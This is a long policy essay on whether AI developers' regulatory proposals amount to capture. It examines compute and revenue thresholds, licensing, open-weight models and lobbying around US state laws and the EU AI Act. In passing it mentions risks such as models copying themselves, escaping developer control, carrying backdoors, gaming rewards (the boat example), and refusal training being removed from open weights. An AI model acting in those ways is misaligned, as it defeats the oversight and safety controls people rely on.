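OpenAI released its proposal eight days before Anthropic's. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found that OpenAI's proposal spelled out preemption of state law far more fully than it defined its thresholds. This leaves OpenAI free to argue for almost any threshold later, and suggests that the company had thought hardest about preemption.

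According to Morrison Foerster, the New York amendment replaced the bill's definition of large developers, which was based on computing costs, with California's revenue test. Hochul's conditions made the change possible, but neither the bill text nor the law firms' summaries name a company that asked for it.

### Who is above the thresholds now?

Compute thresholds burden very few companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as the developers that Anthropic's proposal would cover, with Meta as a possible fifth. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and xAI in 2023, so the proposal would cover newcomers, but only ones that grew very fast. None of the five is Chinese, and Meta is the best known of them for releasing open-weight models.

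The list is an informed guess, because most leading developers no longer publish how much computation they use. New York should have a more reliable list from 2027, when large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it every two years. Those developers will also share the cost of the office that oversees them. If the office cost $10 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $2 million, and a sixth qualifying company would lower the others' shares.

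DeepSeek and Meta have each published enough about an open-weight model to estimate its training compute. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from the same year, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American one.

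DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, on V3. The California committee's analysis lists R1 as an example of a modern frontier model, yet R1 falls far short of the bill's definition of one. The trade groups' argument has the same flaw. Deleting the revenue test would not have brought DeepSeek under SB 53, because the compute threshold already excluded it.

Both models are now two years old, and training runs have grown since then. A Chinese start-up that crossed 10²⁶ today would face only California's lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million. Alibaba, which also publishes open-weight models, has far more revenue than that and would face the full set of duties with its first model above the threshold, though California might not be able to collect a fine from it.

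### How a fixed number ages

As computation gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers smaller developers. If the price of computation halves every two years, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that costs $123 million in 2026 will cost $61 million in 2028, $31 million in 2030 and $15 million in 2032. A threshold that only the largest companies could reach when legislators chose it would then apply to ordinary start-ups, although nobody had voted to regulate them. An incumbent that wanted to burden later entrants could therefore do so just by supporting a fixed threshold.

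The largest models will meanwhile be far above the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The California analysis cites projections that some models would use about 100 times as much computation in 2026 as those of 2023 did, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. A common estimate for GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On those projections, the largest runs would use about 20 times the threshold this year and 2,000 times in 2030. Developers just above the threshold would then be far behind the leaders.

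The revenue tests in SB 53 and the RAISE Act remove most of this problem. A start-up that crosses 10²⁶ in 2032 will have to write a short transparency report and report serious incidents, which is a small burden. Compliance would become a serious burden only at $500 million in revenue, based on the earlier cost calculations. Neither state adjusts that figure for inflation, though Anthropic's proposal does. At 3% annual inflation, $500 million in 2036 will buy what $372 million buys now. The European threshold has no revenue test, so it is the most likely to catch companies lawmakers never had in mind, unless the European Commission raises it.

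Training methods also improve, which has the opposite effect. As developers learn to get the same ability from less computation, a model dangerous enough to concern legislators can fall below the threshold. If better methods halved the requirement each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2029. California's law would no longer apply to a developer that trained only such models, though Europe's would. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day need separate legislation.

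A fixed threshold can become too low for fairness and too high for safety at the same time, so someone must be able to raise or lower it. An earlier version of SB 53 let the state's attorney general redefine which developers it covered. The final version removed that power and instead has the Department of Technology report to the legislature each year, but the department can only recommend changes. The first report is due by January 1, 2027.

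The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The official would have to take account of more efficient training methods, even though these are a reason for lower thresholds. The restriction protects newcomers from being covered just because chips get cheaper. It also means that widening the law's coverage would require a vote in Congress, while narrowing it would not. The bill's text does not show who wanted this restriction. Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, presented the narrow coverage as a virtue in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, saying the bill would focus on a "handful of companies" and leave start-ups alone.

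For now, the American thresholds are much better evidence against capture that raises barriers to entry than for it, because amendments in both states raised the threshold at which the heavier duties begin. The suspicion that developers weakened the rules is harder to dismiss, because a law that covers five companies does little if the duties it puts on them are weak.

One gap in the FRONTIER Act does favour newcomers that spend heavily but have little revenue. A developer counts as large only if it passes both a revenue test and a spending test, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on a very capable model and sold nothing would be in neither upper tier. SB 53 has the same gap because its test uses only revenue. Anthropic's proposal would close the gap by making either test sufficient. There is a sound safety reason for this, because a model can be stolen or escape its developer's control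 before it earns any revenue, but the change would also be convenient for Anthropic because it would cover some well-funded rivals that don't yet have customers.

### Fine-tuning, distillation and long answers

After a model's first training run, developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, and they use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all count the compute used in this later training toward the total. A developer that uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP on the first run and 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning therefore crosses the threshold.

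This rule could have seriously harmed small firms that adapt other people's open-weight models, but the state laws' definition of a frontier developer seems to exclude them. It depends on the computation that the person in question "has used, or intends to use". Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and uses another 10²² FLOP to adapt it to read medical records. The finished model is above the threshold, but the start-up has used only a tiny fraction of the total, so on the natural reading it has none of a frontier developer's obligations. The trade groups asked California to specify that the original developer is also not responsible for what others do to its model. If both readings were adopted, nobody would be responsible for testing some heavily modified models.

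Developers can produce a capable model with less compute through distillation, in which they use a large model, or the text it produces, to train a small one with similar abilities. Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fiftieth of the American threshold.

The version of the RAISE Act that Hochul first signed covered distilled models if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. At the H100 price in the first table, $5 million buys about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so this clause covered much smaller models than the main one did. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version adopted California's definition of a covered model, which has no separate rule for distilled models.

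Most small developers gained nothing when the clause was dropped, because it had never applied to them. The December version defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computation for frontier models, far more than a start-up with a single $6 million distilled model would have spent. The clause mainly affected large developers' own small models, so dropping it looks more like weakening the rules than removing a barrier.

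None of the American thresholds counts the computation a model uses to answer questions after training. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 1 trillion active parameters that produces 100,000 tokens before answering a hard question uses about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Six hundred million such answers would use as much computation as the training run in the first example. Many current models do better on hard problems when they can work longer, so a developer can make a model more capable by using computation that the thresholds exclude.

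A threshold that counts only training compute excludes the compute used to run the model. A small developer could therefore stay under the threshold by running a modest model for longer on each problem. But this takes many chips, which someone has to pay for, and incumbents have the most. The exclusion probably matters more for safety than for competition, because two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they do when one has a thousand times as long to work on a problem.

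### Other ways to decide who is covered

Regulating models by what they can do seems the obvious alternative. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. An early version of SB 1047 was partly based on capability. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, it also covered models below 10²⁶ FLOP if their developers expected them to match the performance of 2024 models above that threshold.

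A capability test tracks danger more closely than a compute threshold does, but it burdens every developer near the boundary. A developer knows its training computation before it starts, or can estimate it in an afternoon. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, the developer has to run something like Halden's $3 million test, and a small company would have to pay for it just to learn that the law does not apply. Capability tests also do badly on all three criteria that SB 53 tells the Department of Technology to prefer in a definition, which are that it is simple, that developers can apply it before training, and that outsiders can verify it.

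LawAI, a research group on law and AI, proposed a sensible compromise to California's experts, with compute as the initial filter, capability evaluations to refine the result, and exemptions for developers that should not be covered. Only companies that can afford a very large training run would have to pay for expensive tests. The weakness, which DeepSeek exposed, is that a model trained with less compute than the threshold is never tested, however capable it is.

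The EU AI Act gives its regulator more discretion. Under an annex to the act, which the California experts recommended as an example, officials can also consider a model's size, energy use, benchmark scores and number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert them to a risky model below the 10²⁵ threshold. This lets the law cover a developer like DeepSeek. Unlike a fixed threshold, which allows no exceptions, this discretion also gives each company near the boundary a reason to lobby officials about its own case. Those officials would depend on the developers for much of the evidence.

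Another option is to count users. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball sets the threshold at 25 million monthly US users of a developer's AI system, averaged over a year. That would spare almost every start-up and stay meaningful however cheap chips became. But it counts only sessions and requests that go through the developer, so it misses people who download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. It also misses powerful models that a company keeps for its own staff. A user count suits harms that grow with the number of customers, such as bad medical advice, but it is a poor way to identify models that could help one person make a weapon.

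Tests based on revenue or spending are the easiest to check because companies already keep accounts. Anthropic's head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, defended the $500 million figure to WIRED, saying it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". But Anthropic, which WIRED calls a start-up in the same article, passed that figure long ago.

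## Are calls for licensing and limits on open models meant to shut out rivals?

The developers above the thresholds can all afford to write reports. Licensing is more serious, because a company can spend as much as it likes on an application and still not get a licence. Some investors and researchers accuse the leading developers of wanting licences, or something close to them, as protection from competition. In its most persuasive form, the accusation has five steps:

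1. The heads of the leading companies warn that advanced models could cause a catastrophe.
2. They propose that the government should be able to stop a model's release if it fails safety tests.
3. Only rich companies can pay for the tests, wait for the results and keep watching a model after release. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot do the last of these at any price, because it no longer controls the copies.
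4. Start-ups and free models therefore disappear from the top of the market, and the leading companies can charge more.
5. The leaders foresee this, and it is the reason for their warnings.

Only the last step concerns motive. The other steps could all be true even if the chief executive sincerely feared AI, and the public would still have fewer models to choose from.

If the loss of cheap open-weight competitors let Anthropic charge 1% more and keep all its customers, it would collect another $680 million a year at its recent rate of sales, 34 times the hypothetical $20 million compliance bill used earlier. These competitors are also growing. Lawfare reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to whichever model they choose, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of the traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers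 probably care more about price than most, so the share elsewhere may be much lower.

### Altman's licensing proposal

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified at the first of the Senate hearings on AI oversight that Leach later studied. He proposed a new federal agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. He also wanted independent audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself to other computers. He said the rules should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source developers.

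Marc Andreessen replied the next month in an essay that applied Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists theory to AI. He cast the chief executives as bootleggers who would profit from a government-protected cartel. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who invests in AI start-ups, said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture.

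Altman's proposed exemption for small companies partly answers the charge that licensing would shut out rivals. It does little for open-weight models, because withdrawing a licence cannot recall weights that are already public. A cautious agency would therefore have been reluctant to license any open-weight model capable enough to need a licence. LeCun and Ng were probably right that licensing would restrict open models, but their only evidence that this was the motive was that OpenAI stood to gain.

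Congress never created the agency, and OpenAI has since moved away from the idea. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that under the proposal OpenAI published in June 2026, an outside evaluator cannot block a model's deployment. If licensing was a plan to keep competitors out, OpenAI dropped it just as its competitors became much stronger and the plan would have been more useful. The company may also have realised that the agency could block its own models too.

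### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, who was then President Trump's White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). He was responding to a published speech in which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described AI as "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was deeply afraid. Sacks also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

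The speech fits the first step of the accusation but not the second. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) urged the public to force AI companies to share data about jobs, monitor their products' effects on mental health and publish what they know about misaligned models. He did not ask for licences. One of his remarks, that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", does fit Sacks's reading, but he made it while arguing that companies should listen to the public and have transparency rules in place before a crisis came.

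Anthropic had just supported SB 53, which does not require developers to get permission and exempts smaller ones from its heavier duties. Sacks had a better argument when it came to Anthropic's opposition to a federal proposal that would have blocked state AI laws for ten years, because some of those laws apply to small businesses. But the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1, so it is hard to hold one company principally responsible for its failure.

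Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups would help the whole industry. He also wanted to avoid repeating what happened with nuclear power, where in his view governments reacted with overly restrictive rules.

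Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Hoffman's firm, Greylock, has invested in Anthropic, and his praise does not address what a law would do to start-ups. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks in one word.

Anthropic's chief executive gave a fuller answer in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption, which is true, although Anthropic's version set a much lower threshold. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them buy Anthropic's models. That gives Anthropic a good reason to want many start-ups that build products on Claude, but no reason to want start-ups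 that train competing models, which are the ones a licensing regime would affect.

Sacks made the accusation more specific in March 2026, when he said on All-In, a podcast he co-hosts, that Anthropic wanted "a permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", according to the conservative advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026). He allowed that the motive might be ideological, but said such a regime was "regardless" a form of regulatory capture because it would create barriers that new entrants could not overcome.

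At that point Sacks was only partly right about Anthropic's position. The company openly supported export controls on chips, which require exporters to get permission, but for models it had mainly campaigned for transparency. Three months later it asked for much more than transparency.

### The June 2026 proposal

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why he changed his mind. In 2023 and 2024 he thought that nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules, and that a law might impose pointless duties while missing the real dangers. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary policies. Transparency was meant to produce the evidence for a better law later. He now considers the danger proven, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, is so good at finding security flaws in software.

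He compares the regime he wants to the FAA's control of aircraft. His essay lists five elements, and the framework Anthropic published with it gives the details. The framework does not mention open-weight models, so the last column of the table is an inference from its wording.

| Element in the essay | Detail in the framework | Consequence for an open-weight publisher |
|---|---|---|
| A qualified third party tests each model above the compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the others | Developers regularly engage an evaluator with no financial interest in them, starting within six months of the law; the evaluator publishes a review | The evaluator would have to consider what people could do after removing the safeguards |
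| The government can block or deter deployment if the risk is unacceptable | Fines, a ban on releasing further models, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use | Blocking works before release; limits afterwards do not |
| A government agency, or private organisations it authorises, can do the evaluation | The government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random | None in particular |
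| Developers protect model weights from theft and test their own defences | A security programme against outsiders and insiders, with details for the agency on request | The duty to protect the weights loses its point on the day of publication |
| Developers report safety incidents promptly | Within 15 days of discovery | The publisher may never learn of an incident on somebody else's computer |

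The framework is looser than the licensing that the FAA comparison suggests. An airline cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, but a developer does not have to apply for permission under the framework. The agency can step in when it finds one of four violations: the developer failed to complete or publish the required reports and evaluations, its evaluator was unqualified or insufficiently independent, the evaluator lacked time or access, or an assessment found that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards.

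The framework also lists optional limits on the agency. Congress could require the agency to go to court for every remedy, or bar it from acting on its own opinion of the risk. Both limits together would make the regime very different from a licence. Without them, an official who disliked a company could keep finding fault with its evaluator, and the company would in practice need the official's approval. Anthropic left the choice to legislators in the framework, but had to make it when it later drafted a bill based on the framework.

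Amodei also writes that more aggressive measures may become necessary, perhaps soon, if models come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. This lends some support to critics who expect a testing regime to grow.

### A permission regime in practice

Later in June 2026 the Trump administration began restricting frontier models. It forced Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, described the result as a de facto licensing scheme. Fortune (2026) called it "essentially a licensing regime" even after the government had lifted the controls on Anthropic.

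OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that supposedly wanted such a regime, were the first to suffer from it. A rule that delays the most capable new models holds back whoever is ahead and gives everyone else time to catch up. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks also opposed these restrictions, although lifting them would help both companies. His opposition counts in his favour, because someone who only wanted to hurt Anthropic would have kept quiet.

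The government's voluntary safety review that followed apparently excludes open-weight models. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) names Meta and the start-up Reflection AI among the American publishers that would be exempt. If MacCarthy is right, closed developers waited for officials in the summer of 2026 while open-weight publishers did not, which is nearly the reverse of what the accusation predicts.

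The independent British think tank Chatham House judged, in *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), that some of the American measures may help OpenAI and Anthropic "jockey for position" while doing very little to govern what models can do. The measures could help the two companies if, for example, nervous customers come to prefer a model the government has examined.

### Kimi K3 and Dean Ball's post

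In mid-July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, and said it would publish the weights. Krywko (2026) reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that demand was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions within three days. American officials again considered keeping Chinese models out of the country. They had earlier discussed putting Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist and making American companies responsible for the risks of any Chinese model they host.

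Dean Ball, the policy analyst whose draft statute would count users, had recently joined OpenAI as head of strategic futures when he posted about Kimi K3 on X. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) quoted his post. Ball praised the model and did not think copying from American models could explain its quality. He said he might be fine with open weights at this level of risk, but was surprised that the Chinese government was fine with them.

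He also argued that open-weight models deter investment in AI, because a company cannot easily recover the cost of training a model that others can run for free. He thought this would end with the state providing AI as a public service, which he called "full AI communism" and a "dystopian hellscape".

In the most controversial part, Ball expected the administration to treat Chinese models as a threat, but thought it would not need to ban them. Officials could instead warn that the models might contain backdoors, or hidden ways in for an attacker. "You just create enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off," he wrote. A bank that read such a warning would probably stop using Kimi K3 even if no one had found a backdoor.

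Dellinger treats this as advice to the government, but the words he quotes fit a prediction at least as well, since Ball was explaining how officials could get their way. The post also doesn't establish what OpenAI wanted. Ball wrote in the first person about his own reactions, and about a week later OpenAI signed a public letter in favour of open-weight models. Still, readers had reason to notice how closely Ball's argument about investment matched his employer's commercial interest.

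Sacks responded that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Ball's post is weak evidence for that. The warning would be a serious matter if a company ever obtained one without evidence of a backdoor, because a competitor cannot disprove a vague official suspicion the way it can pass a test. The idea was also plausible, since Just Security's list of proposed measures included warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. The public record does not show who suggested them.

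### What the companies want for open-weight models

OpenAI and Google signed Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which appeared in late July. Its signatories, who soon numbered more than 200, argued that open weights strengthen competition and expand access to AI. OpenAI and Google publish some smaller open-weight models, so they gave up little by signing. Anthropic was the only major AI company that did not sign, according to *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, an article by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital.

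A few days later, Amodei wrote in a statement from Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop terrorists or hostile governments from using them. He acknowledged that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

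Amodei does want mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. This goes further than the June framework in one respect, because the framework would let a start-up below both the revenue and the spending thresholds publish the world's most capable open-weight model without a test. Under the rule he described in July, testing would depend on the model's capability, and he expected start-ups to be exempt only because their models would be less capable.

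Suppose two companies have models that could help an amateur make a pathogen, and both models fail the test. The closed developer can add a filter on its servers, watch for suspicious customers and try again. The open-weight publisher can train its model to refuse, but anyone who downloads it may be able to train the refusal away, so the test is much harder for the publisher to pass. Amodei hopes that new training methods will narrow this difference, and cites research by Anthropic and AE Studio. Until they do, a strict test would in effect limit open-weight models above some level of ability, even if the law never mentioned them.

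That limit might be justified, since the second model really would be more dangerous. It would also benefit Anthropic.

Testing requirements are harder to apply to foreign models, since the United States cannot compel the Chinese company Moonshot to submit Kimi K3. Amodei accepts that tests would have to be global to work, and hopes China would cooperate because it also fears biological weapons. He does not explain in his statement what should happen if a Chinese company refuses. Congress could ignore the refusal, but the tests would then bind American publishers and not Chinese ones. Or it could forbid American businesses to use untested models, which would amount to the ban he rejects. He also supports tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation of American models. Both measures would slow the companies that now publish the strongest competing open-weight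 models.

OpenAI's proposal would probably burden open-weight publishers less. If the evaluator cannot block deployment, a company can publish its weights even after a bad result, and mainly has to pay for the evaluation and bear the embarrassment. Hassabis has suggested a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Its effect on open models would depend on who controls it. If closed developers paid for it and sat on its board, they would have a say in the tests their open-weight competitors had to pass.

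### Amodei's answer to Gavin Baker

In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that people he trusted had heard Anthropic's Dario Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Baker later thanked someone who had disputed the story for "setting the record straight", but said that serious people in Silicon Valley believed it because it fitted Amodei's public statements. The story is poor evidence that Anthropic plans a monopoly, because it was second-hand and Baker no longer insisted on it.

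Baker had also argued that society must either use regulation to concentrate AI in the hands of a few companies and politicians or distribute it widely. Amodei replied that this was a false choice. He wrote that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power, and that whether a rule concentrates or limits power depends on what it contains. He compared fair institutions to courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

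The comparison with a court holds only if the agency is similarly impartial. The Interstate Commerce Commission also had formal procedures, yet for forty years it ruled against most would-be truckers. An AI agency would deal regularly with the same few companies, whereas a court isn't responsible for a particular industry.

Amodei claimed more concretely that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. He cited the exemptions in SB 53 and SB 1047, stricter tests for frontier models than for those behind them, and a scheme to pace only the most advanced models. The exemptions are real, but a challenger loses these advantages as it catches up, and once its model matches the leaders', it faces the same tests with fewer staff and less money.

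Amodei also argued that AI concentrates power with or without regulation, because the best models need so much computation. He thinks open weights help only somewhat, since whoever owns the most chips can still run the most copies. This is a fair point about power, but a weaker one about prices, because many companies can rent enough chips to serve a published model, and competition among them keeps the price low.

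Sacks answered that an agency would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driver-licensing offices known for long queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while China went ahead without the same constraints. Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite health inspections and labour laws, and that China already regulates some aspects of AI more strictly than the United States. The restaurants show that safety rules and competition can coexist, but they are a poor guide to frontier models because opening a restaurant is cheap by comparison. Amodei's own comparison, to aviation, is less reassuring because two companies, Boeing and Airbus, make nearly all the world's large airliners. The enormous cost of designing an aircraft probably explains most of that concentration, but certification adds to the cost.

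### What the accusers stand to gain

Sacks reportedly has stakes in nearly 500 companies with ties to AI. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups and helps fund Leading the Future, the super PAC that fights state AI rules. LeCun worked for Meta while it was the best-known American publisher of open-weight models, and Meta would have needed licences for the strongest ones. Jensen Huang of Nvidia promoted the July letter in his first post on X. Nvidia sells chips to closed developers as well, but open-weight models create many more customers who need their own chips. The export controls that Amodei wants would also reduce Nvidia's sales in China.

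Critics who profit from light rules can still be right that heavy ones protect incumbents, just as Anthropic can profit from a test for biological weapons that the public needs. Because both sides have interests at stake, neither side's sincerity should count for much, and the wording of the proposals should count for more.

### Sincere proposals can still entrench their authors

The dates don't fit the simplest version of the accusation, that the leaders invented their fears to win regulation. Clark and Amodei published a warning about badly chosen goals in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI and it had no chatbot to sell. Their example was a boat in a video game that kept circling to collect points, repeatedly catching fire, instead of finishing the race. No internal document like Philip Morris's has become public showing that an AI company sought licensing to exclude competitors.

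Sacks avoids this difficulty by changing the definition when he says the effect is capture "regardless" of motive. Carpenter and Moss require intent, so by their definition a rule that protects incumbents unintentionally is a mistake or a side effect, not capture. The distinction won't matter to a start-up that cannot release its model, but it should matter to legislators because it affects the remedy. If a company's motive is bad, they should distrust its next proposal too, but if only the effect is bad, they can keep the proposal and change the clause that causes it.

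Sincere people can also choose remedies that suit them without noticing. A developer that sells access through its own servers already has filters, monitoring and the power to withdraw a model, so a rule requiring all three will seem reasonable to its staff. They may never have had to think about how someone without servers could comply.

The proposals made up to August 2026 appear to have little effect on most start-ups, because the thresholds exempt them. They could have a large effect on open-weight models near the frontier, depending on how evaluators measure danger. For example, Ball, who works for a closed developer and dislikes where open weights are heading, thought the risk from Kimi K3 might be acceptable. An evaluator who agreed would have to allow it, however much business it took from OpenAI and Anthropic.

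## Have AI developers pushed lawmakers towards weaker rules?

Sacks and Andreessen accuse the leading developers of wanting too much regulation, while many academics and campaigners accuse the same companies of stripping it out of bills. The second charge is easier to test because legislatures publish successive drafts, so anyone can see which duties were removed. But drafts seldom show who wanted a deletion, and legislators weaken bills for plenty of reasons of their own. A company's letter, a leaked paper or a remark by the bill's sponsor can sometimes link a deletion to a company.

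### The EU AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it reserved the strictest duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, because one customer might use them for recruitment and another for poetry. In 2022 legislators considered treating systems as high-risk if they produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. OpenAI objected in a paper it sent to officials that September, which Time revealed in June 2023. The company argued that GPT-3, then its main language model, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It thought a separate duty to label AI-generated content would be enough.

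Legislators dropped the idea. The text that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 set separate duties for large general-purpose models, including testing and documentation, but did not automatically class them as high-risk. The final Act of 2024 takes the same approach. OpenAI therefore got the change of category it wanted but still came under the law. Its paper is good evidence that it tried to influence this clause, but weaker evidence that it succeeded. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to put the burden on the businesses that use a model, and the original idea was so broad that it could have failed without any of them. Taken literally, it would have covered even a program that drafts birthday greetings. The timing is more embarrassing for OpenAI, because Altman asked American senators for a licensing agency in May 2023, a month before the public learned that his company had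 been asking Europe for lighter treatment.

European start-ups led the next round of lobbying. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of large general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, instead of binding duties. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany had campaigned for the law to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. Birhane and colleagues note that Mistral's lobbyist Cédric O, a former French official, was also a shareholder in the company.

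Negotiators rejected pure self-regulation that December. They kept binding duties for all general-purpose models and added stricter ones above 10²⁵ FLOP, but exempted open-weight models below that threshold from most of the documentation requirements. Every model Mistral had published by then was well below the threshold. The company got perhaps half of what it had asked for, and the French government might have protected a promising national company even without lobbying. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and some members of the European Parliament suspected that the start-up had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf, though nobody has shown that it had. Birhane and colleagues list recruiting small firms to oppose a rule as one of 27 mechanisms of capture. The tactic can appeal to large firms because a European minister will listen more warmly to a local start-up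 than to Microsoft.

The origin of the Act's exemption for open-source software is better documented. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, point out that Google asked the Commission in 2021 to exclude such software from the law, and that the final Act exempts it. The exemption is narrower than Google's request, because it does not apply to high-risk systems, banned uses or systems with transparency duties. Groups such as Creative Commons and Hugging Face also wanted an open-source exemption. Google also argued that some privacy-protecting methods, which train a model without gathering the data in one place, would make it impossible to give officials direct access to datasets. The final Act contains no explicit exemption for those methods.

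### The European code of practice

The Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers an accepted way to show that they comply with the law. The Commission appointed independent experts to write the code, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that large developers had their own workshops with the drafters, while civil society groups had far less opportunity to speak to them. According to Birhane and colleagues, each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional.

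The drafters had a fair reason to meet developers separately, because only developers could sign the code and they knew what it would require of their staff. The meetings also gave companies more chances to object, and their objections seem to have had more effect on some subjects than on others. The final code of July 2025 still included commitments for developers of the largest models to assess catastrophic risks and, with some exceptions, to bring in independent evaluators, which no American law then required. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. If the code had been written to suit the companies, all of them would probably have signed it in full. The published drafts do not show whether the human-rights clauses became optional because of the workshops or because the experts thought other European laws covered the subject.

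Industry pressure continued after the Act passed. Birhane and colleagues criticise the Commission for uncritically adopting the companies' call to "simplify" the Act before it had taken full effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses. While a delay lasts, it weakens the law as much as deleting the rules would, although the technical standards that companies needed to comply were also late.

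### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. According to a California Senate analysis, a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed developers' annual certification reports. That summer an analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "a strong framework for effective oversight". The attorney general could have sought penalties from a developer that neglected its duties, even if nobody had been harmed.

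OpenAI, Google, Meta and many investors opposed the bill. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener in August that the bill would hinder innovation and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. Yet by then the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it applied to almost no start-ups.

In 2024, large AI developers fought a bill that exempted small firms. People who fear that incumbents use regulation to raise barriers to entry would not expect this, but it fits Salop and Scheffman's condition, because a rule that drives out no rivals only adds to a company's costs. The opposition refutes the idea that large developers welcome any regulation they can afford, but not the idea that they would welcome a rule aimed at small competitors. OpenAI and Google opposed the bill even though it could have hurt Meta more than companies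 that sell access to models through their own servers. Meta publishes open-weight models, and publishers of such models feared liability for what strangers might do with them.

Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if Wiener replaced what it called "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with a deterrence model, which would punish companies mainly after a catastrophe. The table compares the bill before and after Wiener's amendments of August 15.

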